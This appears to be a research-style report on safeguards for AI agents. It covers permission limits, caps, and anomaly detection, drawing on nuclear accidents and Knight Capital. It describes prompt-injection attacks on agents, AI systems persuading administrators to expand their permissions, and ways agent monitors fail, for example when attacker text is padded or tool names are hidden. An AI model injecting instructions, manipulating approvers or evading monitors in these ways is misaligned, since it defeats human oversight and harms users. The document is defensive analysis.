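AI developers commonly use safeguards that sort content. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey by the industry body Frontier Model Forum of practice among its member developers, describes automated classifiers that examine a model's inputs and outputs. It also describes how developers use threat models to choose their mitigations and decide how strict to make them. A classifier designed this way can miss threats that the threat model omits, even if every route to harm passes through the classifier.

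Some checks fall between closing and sorting. A spending cap of $500 a day limits how much money the company can lose directly, and it requires no judgement about what a payment is for, but it doesn't limit the damage someone could do with $500. Under the security rule of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. This closes many channels without any description of harm, but the channels the task needs stay open and may still need a check that sorts.

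### The reactor containment building

Nuclear engineers have long used a safeguard of this kind, called a containment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines it as a gas-tight shell or other enclosure that confines radioactive material which might otherwise escape in an accident. The shell does not depend on anyone correctly predicting which valve will stick or which mistake an operator will make. John Kemeny, who chaired the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, explained in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) that, in theory, any radiation that escapes from the reactor should stay within the building, which operators can seal off from the outside world.

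The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when pumps failed and a relief valve stuck open. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the instruments indicated that the valve was closed. Operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. The containment building remained intact and held almost all of the radioactive material. The roughly two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray.

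The building held even though regulators had concentrated on a different kind of accident. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* criticises the NRC for focusing on large breaks in the cooling system and neglecting small ones like the stuck valve. During licensing, the NRC had accepted the plant owner's claim that hydrogen would not build up significantly in the building until weeks after a large break. In the actual accident, enough hydrogen formed within ten hours to cause a burn or explosion that raised the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch.

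The accident was foreseeable, though. A 1974 government study had analysed small breaks and found them much more likely than large ones. The Kemeny Commission concluded that someone should have expected an accident like this, given how many years American reactors had been running. The containment protected people from a route to harm that the study had identified but regulators had largely ignored.

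The containment building did not block every route either, because pipes carried coolant from it to an auxiliary building next door. An article from the American Institute of Physics (AIP) explains that radiation alone, however intense, would not trigger the system that sealed the containment. Operators could also reopen the pipes by hand after the building had been sealed, and they did. Some of the pipes leaked. The radioactive material that escaped went out through the chimney of the auxiliary building, which Kemeny described as normally the least important part of the plant.

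The Kemeny Commission estimated that the Three Mile Island accident released only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine into the environment, along with 2.4 million to 13 million curies of noble gases. But about four million curies of iodine were in tanks in the auxiliary building, outside the containment, so the low iodine release was partly due to barriers beyond the containment wall. Those barriers included charcoal filters that earlier misuse had partly exhausted, and the NRC had waived the required tests for one set of them.

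At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the containments failed. An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 cut off electrical power, and three reactor cores melted. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2015, explains that the designers had not built the primary containment vessels to withstand the pressure of a severe accident. The plant had therefore added vents in the 1990s so that operators could release some gas to keep a vessel from bursting. A vent is a deliberate opening in the barrier, so using it meant accepting some radioactive release to avoid a larger one.

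The vents were hard to use without power and compressed air. At Unit 1, operators took 14.5 hours to carry out the order to vent. They also vented Unit 3, but the vessels at both units eventually failed, and venting never worked at Unit 2. Flooding had disabled both the reactor cooling equipment and the means of controlling the vents, an example of common-cause failure.

Some of the gas also left by exits that nobody had identified. Early on 12 March the pressure in the Unit 1 containment fell although no one had opened a vent, and the IAEA attributes the drop to an "unknown path". Hydrogen from Unit 3 travelled through a shared ventilation system into the Unit 4 building and exploded there, even though Unit 4 had been shut down for inspection and had no fuel in its reactor. An analyst who treated each unit as a separate graph would have missed this route.

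Both accidents began in ways that safety analysts had neglected, but the containments came under very different strain. At Three Mile Island, the core seemed adequately cooled by the evening of the first day. At Fukushima, Unit 1 received its first water about 12 hours after the tsunami, when the fuel was already badly damaged, and later went another 18 hours without any. A containment can work regardless of how the fuel came to melt, but it can withstand only so much pressure and heat. Checks on AI systems have limits too. A clerk who can properly review ten payment requests a day may not cope if an agent sends ten thousand.

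### Evidence for AI mitigations against unexpected risks

Bengio and colleagues suggest that some AI safeguards are similarly general. They list nine ways to reduce risk, including access controls, continuous monitoring, staged release and if-then commitments, and write that these can mitigate "a range of risks, including some unexpected risks". They cite no source for this claim and do not specify which of the nine would work against which unexpected risks.

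The statement is plausible for access controls, which can close a channel whatever the threat. It is also plausible for staged release, because a developer who has not yet released a model widely has more options if an unexpected harm appears. If-then commitments are a weaker example because they take effect when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold, and a harm that requires none of those capabilities would not trigger them.

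Bengio and colleagues cite research for the claim that sandboxing an agent, by restricting its ability to post to the internet or edit a computer's files, can prevent unexpected harms from unexpected actions. Sandboxing closes a channel through which the agent could cause harm. Like other safeguards that do this, it isn't always possible when the agent's job is to act directly in the world.

There is little evidence that such measures work outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world is limited, partly because companies do too little incident reporting and monitoring. They also call for more research on how robust mitigations are in practice. Their review covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the agent incidents of 2026.

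## What can limits on permissions and resources guarantee?

Limits on permissions can close off routes to harm that nobody has foreseen, and engineers have used them on ordinary software for half a century. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, mainly to limit damage from accidents and errors. In one of its examples, an airline lets a reservation agent make and cancel bookings but not print a passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to a manager.

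Two of their other principles concern how to enforce such limits. Under fail-safe defaults, the computer refuses access unless a rule grants it. If the designer forgets a rule, a user loses access and complains, so the designer soon learns of the mistake. If the designer instead lists what to forbid, anything missing from the list stays open, and nobody may notice. Under complete mediation, the computer checks every access to every object, including during start-up and maintenance.

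Saltzer and Schroeder did not think these principles could prove a system secure. Preventing all unauthorised use is a "negative" requirement, and designers could prove that a system meets it only by showing that they had anticipated every possible threat. Least privilege supports the narrower guarantee that a system can't do anything that needs a permission it lacks, provided the enforcement works.

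Sometimes there is no single "least" set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For 30% to 33% of tasks built from Microsoft's tables, and about 3% of those built from Google's resource groupings, no sufficient set is smaller than all the others. For example, a program that needs to read a project's metadata in Google's BigQuery database can use either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations, including some that change data, while the other covers 565 operations but is read-only. The better choice depends on whether the developer is more worried about tampering or leaks. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so deployed agents may face this problem more or less often.

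### Restricting an AI system's surroundings

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) apply least privilege to loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They would ideally base safeguards on the system's capabilities, but experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, which smaller skills make up each one, and how much of each is dangerous. For example, experts dispute whether an AI system must be able to copy itself before its autonomous spread becomes a threat. They also have no agreed way to assess several moderate capabilities together.

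Stix and colleagues therefore propose restricting the deployment context, affordances and permissions of an AI system, all of which lie outside the model. The deployment context is the system's task and setting. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses less danger than one that helps choose targets, though the military uses both. An affordance is a resource or opportunity through which the system can affect the world, such as an email account. A permission authorises the system to use an affordance. For example, a system with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them.

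Stix and colleagues would rule out some deployments altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. In other deployments, they would grant only the affordances and permissions the task requires. A deployer can follow this rule without deciding which capabilities are dangerous. But Stix and colleagues also advise deployers to consider every action an affordance could enable, and nobody can do this for something as general as the ability to run code. The framework works best where the deployer can withhold the affordance.

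### Removing two permissions from a classification assistant

Deployers also need to decide which permissions to remove first. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) suggest testing the AI system on questions modelled on its real work and studying its wrong answers. The deployer then removes permissions that are needed to carry out the wrong answers but not the right one.

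In one invented example, an intelligence agency's AI assistant has 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines are marked unclassified, secret or top secret, and others are unmarked. An analyst with only secret clearance asks for a summary. The assistant should summarise only the lines already marked secret or below, suggest markings for the rest, and tell the analyst that a human must review the suggestions.

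Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the assistant would plausibly need to carry out the wrong answers, and remove two of them. The assistant may no longer write markings into the notes (permission 6) or use unmarked lines in a summary (permission 9).

| Wrong answer | Effect of removing permission 6 | Effect of removing permission 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every unmarked line top secret and leave those lines out of the summary | Blocks the excessive classification | None needed |
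| Mark every unmarked line unclassified and include those lines | Blocks the false markings | Blocks the possible leak |
| Leave the lines unmarked and include them anyway | None | Blocks the possible leak |

Pistillo and colleagues credit both removals with blocking the first wrong answer, but removing permission 6 alone seems to be enough, since that answer never uses the unmarked lines in the summary. The right answer is still possible because the assistant can suggest a marking without editing the notes.

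They assume that the agency can enforce these limits, which would be harder for permission 9. The assistant has to read the unmarked lines to suggest markings, so the agency can't simply hide them. The agency might need to split the work between two copies of the assistant, one that reads everything but only suggests markings, and another that sees only the marked lines and writes the summary.

The method also begins from observed errors, so it can miss errors that the test questions don't elicit. It removes a permission only if some wrong answer uses it. Strict least privilege would also remove permissions that neither the right answer nor any wrong answer needs, and an unforeseen route might use one of these. In the example, the assistant keeps its access to the unclassified, secret and top-secret networks. None of the wrong answers involves copying a file from one network to another, so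 the method gives the agency no reason to block such copying. Pistillo and colleagues offer the method as a complement to threat modelling, and acknowledge that benchmarks can be unrealistic and incomplete. The method's practical advantage is that a deployer can start without mapping every permission.

### Caps on data, money, actions and computing

A cap permits an activity but limits its amount. If a cap limits losses to *c* a day, and someone stops the system after *t* days, the total loss is at most *c* × *t*, whatever route the system takes. For this to hold, the cap must cover every way the loss can occur. The developer also needs a realistic estimate of *t*, the time it would take to notice a problem and respond.

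When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Because the weights take up a lot of space, a low limit delays the thief, and unusually heavy traffic can alert the company to block the transfer. In a longer report on these protections, Anthropic described the limits as preliminary and gave no figures. It expects eventually to set them low enough that a thief would struggle to remove the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems.

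As an invented example, suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 50 gigabytes a day. The theft would take 2,000 / 50 = 40 days. If the company noticed and responded within a week, the thief would have at most 350 gigabytes, or 17.5% of the weights. This calculation doesn't depend on how the thief got in, but it does depend on the size of the file and the coverage of the limit. Storing each number less precisely might shrink the weights to 500 gigabytes, which would take 10 days to remove. If the limit also applied separately to each of ten compromised accounts, the thief could remove this smaller file in one day. A bandwidth limit gives almost no protection to small secrets, such as a password or a short description of a training method.

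Spending caps have similar limits. If an agent can spend $500 a day and an accountant checks the payments every 30 days, the agent could lose $15,000 before anyone notices. If it can also sign contracts, it could cost the company much more, because the cap applies only to money that leaves the account. Limits on how fast an agent can act give people time to review its work and reverse early mistakes, but they don't help when a single action, such as deleting a database, does the damage.

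A cap on computing power limits how many copies of itself an agent can run and how fast they work. Software normally enforces such caps, but an agent with broad access to a machine might alter that software. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes building controls into the chip that slow its access to memory. The researchers simulated an Nvidia A100, a chip that data centres use to run AI models. Reducing a resource to one-eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80%, so a one-hour job could take about five hours. The slowdown took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

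Some of the controls affect only part of a language model's work. Adding a delay to the chip's L2 cache, a type of fast memory, slowed text generation by 80% but the initial processing of a prompt by only 3%. Ma and colleagues argue that throttling would give people time to investigate or would force the AI system to use a weaker model. They assume that neither an AI system nor a human attacker can alter the chip, and they rely on other methods to detect when to throttle it. A slowdown that adds four weeks to a week-long attack would add only four seconds to a one-second attack.

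### A limit that nothing enforced

The collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital shows how a cap can fail. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, which required brokers to set credit or capital limits in advance and to block any order that exceeded them before it reached an exchange. It also required them to block apparent duplicates and orders with clearly wrong prices or sizes. The rule was in force when Knight's software failed on 1 August 2012.

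According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, a technician had failed in late July to copy new trading software to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. Power Peg should have stopped sending orders once it had filled a customer's request. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of the request had been filled, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

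When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders nonstop. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

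This combination of a missed copy, a reused signal and a forgotten function would have been hard to predict. A cap on Knight's total position would have worked without that prediction, and Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected. But Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders, and relied on staff to watch a display of completed trades. At the average pace of the incident, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

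A cap works only if it is enforced, and the network limits around some AI agents failed in July 2026. But testing a cap is easier than listing every fault that might make it necessary. Knight's engineers could have tried to exceed the $2 million limit in a test to see whether the system blocked the orders, even without foreseeing the Power Peg failure.

Someone may still be able to bypass the cap even if it passes such a test. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that attempts to break into many different computer systems had all gained unauthorised access to information. They recommended keeping protection mechanisms small and simple so that people can inspect them line by line. Anthropic's report said that the company was still reducing exceptions to its security controls and ways to bypass them.

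### Permission systems for AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have built many systems that enforce permissions on AI agents. Most are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The simplest design is a tool filter. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) evaluates a version in which a language model reads the task before the agent starts and limits the agent to the relevant tools.

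An agent sometimes learns what a task requires only as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the messaging service Slack, so the agent needs permission to read those emails and post the summary. In Progent, a language model proposes new rules as the agent learns more, and a conventional program checks whether they allow anything that the old rules did not. Rules that only tighten the limits take effect at once, but any expansion needs approval. If one of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, it might fool both the agent and the model that writes the rules, but the agent still can't forward the inbox unless the approver agrees.

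*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a signed, short-lived token for each approved action. It also checks the source of sensitive details, so an agent can, for example, pay someone the user named but not someone named only in a document that an attacker could have written. In one comparison scenario, tokens with only a time limit and a call limit let eight calls through before reaching the call limit, because that limit applies equally to an attacker's payments and legitimate ones.

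A good result on these tests could come from the model's own resistance to manipulation. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) rules this out by inserting the attacker's action directly, as if the attacker already controlled the model, so that only the permission system can stop it. *SPA* (2026) describes a particularly strict design that tracks where data came from and keeps untrusted data out of sensitive actions.

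The table gives results from AgentDojo, a common benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The models and attacks differ across results, so the table isn't a ranking.

| Safeguard | Attack success | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | Reduced to 6.5% | No loss |
| Progent | 39.9% to 1.0% | Little loss, according to Shi and colleagues |
| AgentCap, with GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | 7.2 points fewer tasks completed without an attack |
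| Bounded Agents, data theft only | 75–100% to 0% | 8.6 or 13.9 points fewer tasks completed under attack |
| SPA, after adding strict data tracking | 0.4% to 0% | Tasks completed fell from 53% to 29% |

No attack succeeded against AgentCap in 949 attacked tasks, but this result is weaker than a guarantee. Even if the tasks were independent random samples, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3% (3 / 949), at 95% confidence. The tasks also reuse the same set of attacks, so they provide little evidence about attacks of a different kind. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao offer a guarantee that no action reaches a tool unless it satisfies the written policy, but a person still has to write a policy that excludes the harm.

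### Permitted actions that add up

An agent with permission to read confidential documents and send emails can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system records the agent's actions and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, but the proof assumes that the list of forbidden combinations covers every such outcome. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, the success rate of data theft on one benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%.

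A cumulative budget doesn't need such a list. Muruaga's system can give each resource a score for potential damage and limit the total, so many small actions can use up the budget just as one large action can. If an agent delegates work to another agent, the amount already used counts against the second agent's budget too. But someone still has to assign sensible scores. The system also tracks actions only within a session, so an attacker can split a forbidden combination of actions between two sessions.

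*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, describes a different gap. In its banking tests, none of the attacks that the benchmark counted as successful involved a harmful action getting past the checks. But attackers still diverted payments to people the user had paid before. A list of approved recipients doesn't show which of them should receive a particular payment. A spending cap wouldn't stop these diversions either, but it would limit the loss.

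### Harms that need few permissions

Some harms require only permission to answer a question. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that some of the attacks that still worked against an older model, GPT-4o, aimed only to make the agent write a particular response. Their system checks tool use, so it never examined these responses. In terms of paths and cuts, the response text is a path that the system doesn't cut. Limiting the text's length would do little, because dangerous advice or a persuasive lie can be very short.

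Persuasion can also weaken the limits themselves. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems might persuade people to grant them more affordances and permissions, or get around the limits in ways nobody can currently foresee. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem with human users. To find out whether a user, O'Hara, could read a file, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, can change the file's access settings, or can change who is allowed to change them. An AI system that can persuade an administrator has, in effect, some control over its own permissions.

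Approval rules can make this harder. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, explain the reason and get a second person's authorisation. The access expires automatically. If a company applied the same rule to an agent's permissions, the agent would have to mislead two people, and mislead them again after the access expired. A deployer can also allow only certain people, such as trained staff, to see an agent's answers. These measures reduce the risk, but they don't put a numerical limit on the harm a persuasive message could do.

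### The cost in usefulness

Limits don't always make agents less useful. With the tool filter, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 67.1% without any defence. Most tasks need only a few tools, so removing the others has little effect on task completion. A classifier that looked for injected instructions reduced the attack success rate to a similar level, 7.9%, but the agent then completed only 42.1% of tasks.

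Stopping the last few attacks can also block legitimate work, though. Without strict data tracking, only four of 949 attacks against SPA succeeded. Adding the tracking stopped those four but cut the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points, because legitimate tasks also rely on untrusted data. For instance, an agent asked to pay a bill may have to take the account number from an email.

How much usefulness an agent loses also depends on who writes the rules. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested Progent with GPT-4o, the agent's task completion rate was about 13 points lower than without a defence. A language model wrote the rules in that test, and they often blocked legitimate actions that it had not predicted. Muruaga tested Progent with handwritten rules and found it about as useful as Bounded Agents in the two settings where the results allowed a comparison. Better rules can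 recover some of the lost usefulness, but people have to write them for each kind of work.

Asking people for approval can recover some more of the loss. In Muruaga's tests, simulated human approval reduced it from 13.9 to 8.6 points. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so the burden on users may be small. But each request gives an AI system another chance to mislead the person reviewing it.

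Agents don't reliably limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to push deployers towards broader permissions as AI systems become more capable. Least privilege offers little protection against that pressure when the job is broad. A coding agent that needs internet access, a company's source code and the ability to run programs will keep most of the permissions an attacker would want.

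## Can anomaly detection catch a harm that nobody described in advance?

A deployer who can't remove an agent's permissions can still watch how the agent uses them. Anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal behaviour, looks well suited to unforeseen routes because the deployer only has to describe ordinary work, not imagine attacks.

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user of a conventional computer system, covering such things as login times and files opened, and reporting any large departure from it. She reasoned that anyone who exploits a weakness in the system has to use it abnormally. If so, security staff don't need to know about the weakness in advance.

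The main alternative to anomaly detection is signature detection, in which staff define in advance what an attack looks like and search for it. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains that signatures find known attacks efficiently but have difficulty with new ones, and that staff must update them often. Anomaly detection could find new attacks, as well as abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to describe in a policy. Such abuses are the main worry with an agent that has broad permissions.

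### How a detector works

Suppose the water company wants to monitor its AI assistant. Its engineers first choose features, which are measurable aspects of the assistant's behaviour, such as how many files it reads and messages it sends each day. They then record a few months of ordinary work and use the records to model normal behaviour. The simplest model uses an average and a standard deviation, which measures how much a figure typically varies. If the assistant sends 40 messages a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 75 messages scores (75 − 40) / 10 = 3.5.

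Finally, the engineers set a threshold. If they choose 3, and the daily counts follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of ordinary days will exceed it, or roughly one day in two years.

Features can also be unusual in combination. For two features, a common score is the Mahalanobis distance *D*:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Here *a* and *b* are the distances of the two features from their averages, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between them. Suppose the assistant usually sends more messages on days when it reads more files (*r* = 0.9). A day when both figures are two standard deviations above average is just a busy day, and *D* is about 2.1. If the assistant reads that many files but sends unusually few messages (*a* = 2, *b* = −2), *D* is about 8.9. Neither figure would trigger an alarm alone, but the combination might mean that the assistant is collecting documents for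 some other purpose.

The engineers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the detector on ordinary work, but estimating the detection rate requires examples of harm, and they have no examples of a harm that nobody has foreseen. The detector's features also limit what it can find. It counts files and messages, so it would miss a single command to shut down the pumps.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

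Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and the detector catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It then raises about 10 true alarms a day (10 × 0.99) and about 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001), so about 1% of its alarms are real.

In general, if a fraction *p* of actions is harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate:

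share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When harm is rare, *f* matters far more than *d*. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm every ten days. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

Axelsson reached a similar conclusion about a small office network that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector flags every intrusion record, a third of its alarms are false when it also flags one in 100,000 harmless records. If it flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on, but studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings are false.

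The company could have a language model review each alarm before a person sees it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, provide realistic error rates for such a reviewer. They tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a language model judge, from the original request and a record of the agent's actions, whether the newest step serves some aim other than the user's. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs, it flagged 87.4% of hijacked runs and 31.3% of harmless ones.

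Applying these rates to the detector's alarms gives:

| Safeguard | Harmful actions flagged per day | Harmless actions flagged per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Detector and reviewer, AgentDojo rates | 8.7 | 38 | 19% |
| Detector and reviewer, AgentDrift rates | 8.7 | 313 | 3% |

At the AgentDojo rates, a small team could check every alarm. But the company would miss about 1.3 harmful actions a day, compared with one every ten days using the detector alone.

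The calculation treats each action like one of the runs in the tests, and assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on flagged actions as on typical ones. It may well be less accurate on flagged actions, because even the harmless ones already looked suspicious. The AgentDrift rates may be the better guide, since 27% of the harmless runs in that test were "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. *TrajAD* (2026), which presents a model specially trained to check agents' work, also reports that general-purpose models struggle to distinguish faulty runs from normal ones.

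The reviewer also relies on a description of harm, though a broad one. AlignmentCheck looks for goals that the user did not set. If a coding assistant breaks a cloud service while doing exactly what an engineer asked, as in the DeepMind reviewers' scenario, the detector might flag the change and the reviewer might then dismiss the alarm.

### Why learned detectors struggled on real networks

By 2010, researchers had published many machine-learning anomaly detectors, but few organisations ran them on working networks. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning works best at recognising things similar to its training examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal activity, so those examples must cover nearly all normal activity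 before it can treat everything else as suspicious.

Anomaly detection is difficult in network traffic because even basic properties, such as the volume of data and the length of connections, vary enormously over short periods. Mistakes also matter more than they do when a shop recommends the wrong book, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. After an alarm, the analyst knows that something is unusual but still has to work out whether it matters, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap.

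Researchers also struggled to measure how well their detectors worked. Companies rarely share traffic records, which contain private information, so many studies relied on old or artificial data.

Sommer and Paxson thought anomaly detection could still be useful, and they advised researchers to give each detector a narrow task and start from a clear threat model. This is sensible engineering advice, but it gives up much of what makes anomaly detection attractive here, because a detector built around a threat model may be no better at catching harm that comes by a route the model omits.

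### When can a detector learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

Some of these difficulties have a mathematical basis. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a detector that trains only on normal examples and then has to separate normal inputs from unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if a single training method, given enough normal examples, can get as close as we like to the best achievable accuracy for every combination of normal and unfamiliar data that the problem allows.

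In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues prove that no method can learn to detect anomalies if the problem allows every combination of normal and anomalous data. One reason is that the two can overlap, and an input that could be either doesn't reveal which it is. But ruling out overlap isn't always enough. For detectors that use a standard type of neural network, they show that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different settings need different designs.

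*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result. It shows that ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the method can use any type of detector and the number of examples need not be fixed in advance. Any finite set of normal examples leaves gaps, and each gap could contain either other normal inputs or unfamiliar ones.

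They also describe conditions under which detection becomes possible. One is a minimum distance between normal and unfamiliar inputs. If every unfamiliar input lies more than five units from every normal one, for example, then any input within five units of a known normal example must also be normal. A detector that flags everything else never misses an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as developers give it more normal examples. Detection can also be learned if normal and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the probabilities of both kinds change smoothly from one input to the next. In both cases, if the normal inputs also lie within a region of limited size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

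These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do better because real data are better behaved. But the minimum distance is hard to justify for an AI agent. In the water company's case, a harmful shutdown command can be identical to a routine one. An attacker who knows what normal behaviour looks like also has reason to stay close to it.

### Tests on AI agents

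Many detectors for AI agents learn from labelled attacks, which makes them closer to signature detection than to Denning's proposal. *DriftNet* (2026) describes one that checks the sequence of an agent's steps for signs of prompt injection. In a test on 1,722 runs, it missed 12 attacks and raised 14 false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that 45% of the test runs were attacks, so both error rates were about 1.5%. Those rates are low, but if only one run in 100,000 were an attack, they would produce about 1,500 false alarms for every real attack.

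The attacks in that test also came from the same benchmark as the training examples. To see how detectors handle less familiar data, Abbasi and colleagues trained several on AgentDrift, which has 12,536 runs in email, banking, web, coding and medical settings. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless run. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

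A version of DriftNet's design trained on AgentDrift scored 0.998 on new AgentDrift runs but 0.481 on AgentDojo. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, although the same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, scored about 0.93, but it may have had some advantage because Meta had already evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo.

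The trained detectors seem to have learned how each benchmark was made. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, so a simple text search would identify nearly all the attacks. In AgentDrift, several detectors relied on the length of the text that tools returned. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the attacker's text, one detector's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and another's from 68.2% to zero. They did not check whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent.

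New tools also caused errors. When the researchers hid every tool's name, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some of the names during training largely fixed this, but the detector still became worse at ranking attacks above harmless runs. A company that regularly connects its agents to new services would have to keep checking for such failures.

*Skynet* (2026) is closer to the original idea of anomaly detection because it learns only from normal runs. It represents each run as a graph of steps and their connections, and measures how far a new run lies from the normal ones. During training, it compares each normal run with one altered version that keeps the essential structure and another that breaks it. The designers therefore don't need examples of real attacks, but they still have to decide which changes count as breaking the structure.

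According to Abbasi and colleagues, *Skynet*'s tests included types of anomaly absent from its training. But some of its normal and anomalous runs came from different sources, so a detector could do well by recognising the source. They also reviewed ten other evaluations of agent detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the runs in every test that mixed them with normal runs, and no study varied that share to test what happens when attacks are rare.

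False alarms can be a serious problem even before accounting for how rare harmful activity is. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier detector, trained on about 35,000 synthetic records, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

### Tests on model internals

An agent's harmful action may look normal from the outside even though the model arrived at it in an unusual way. Researchers have therefore tried to detect anomalies inside models, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection.

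Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names similar to "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 names similar to "Bob". They then fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy questions with Alice-like names, and tested them on harder questions with new names of both kinds.

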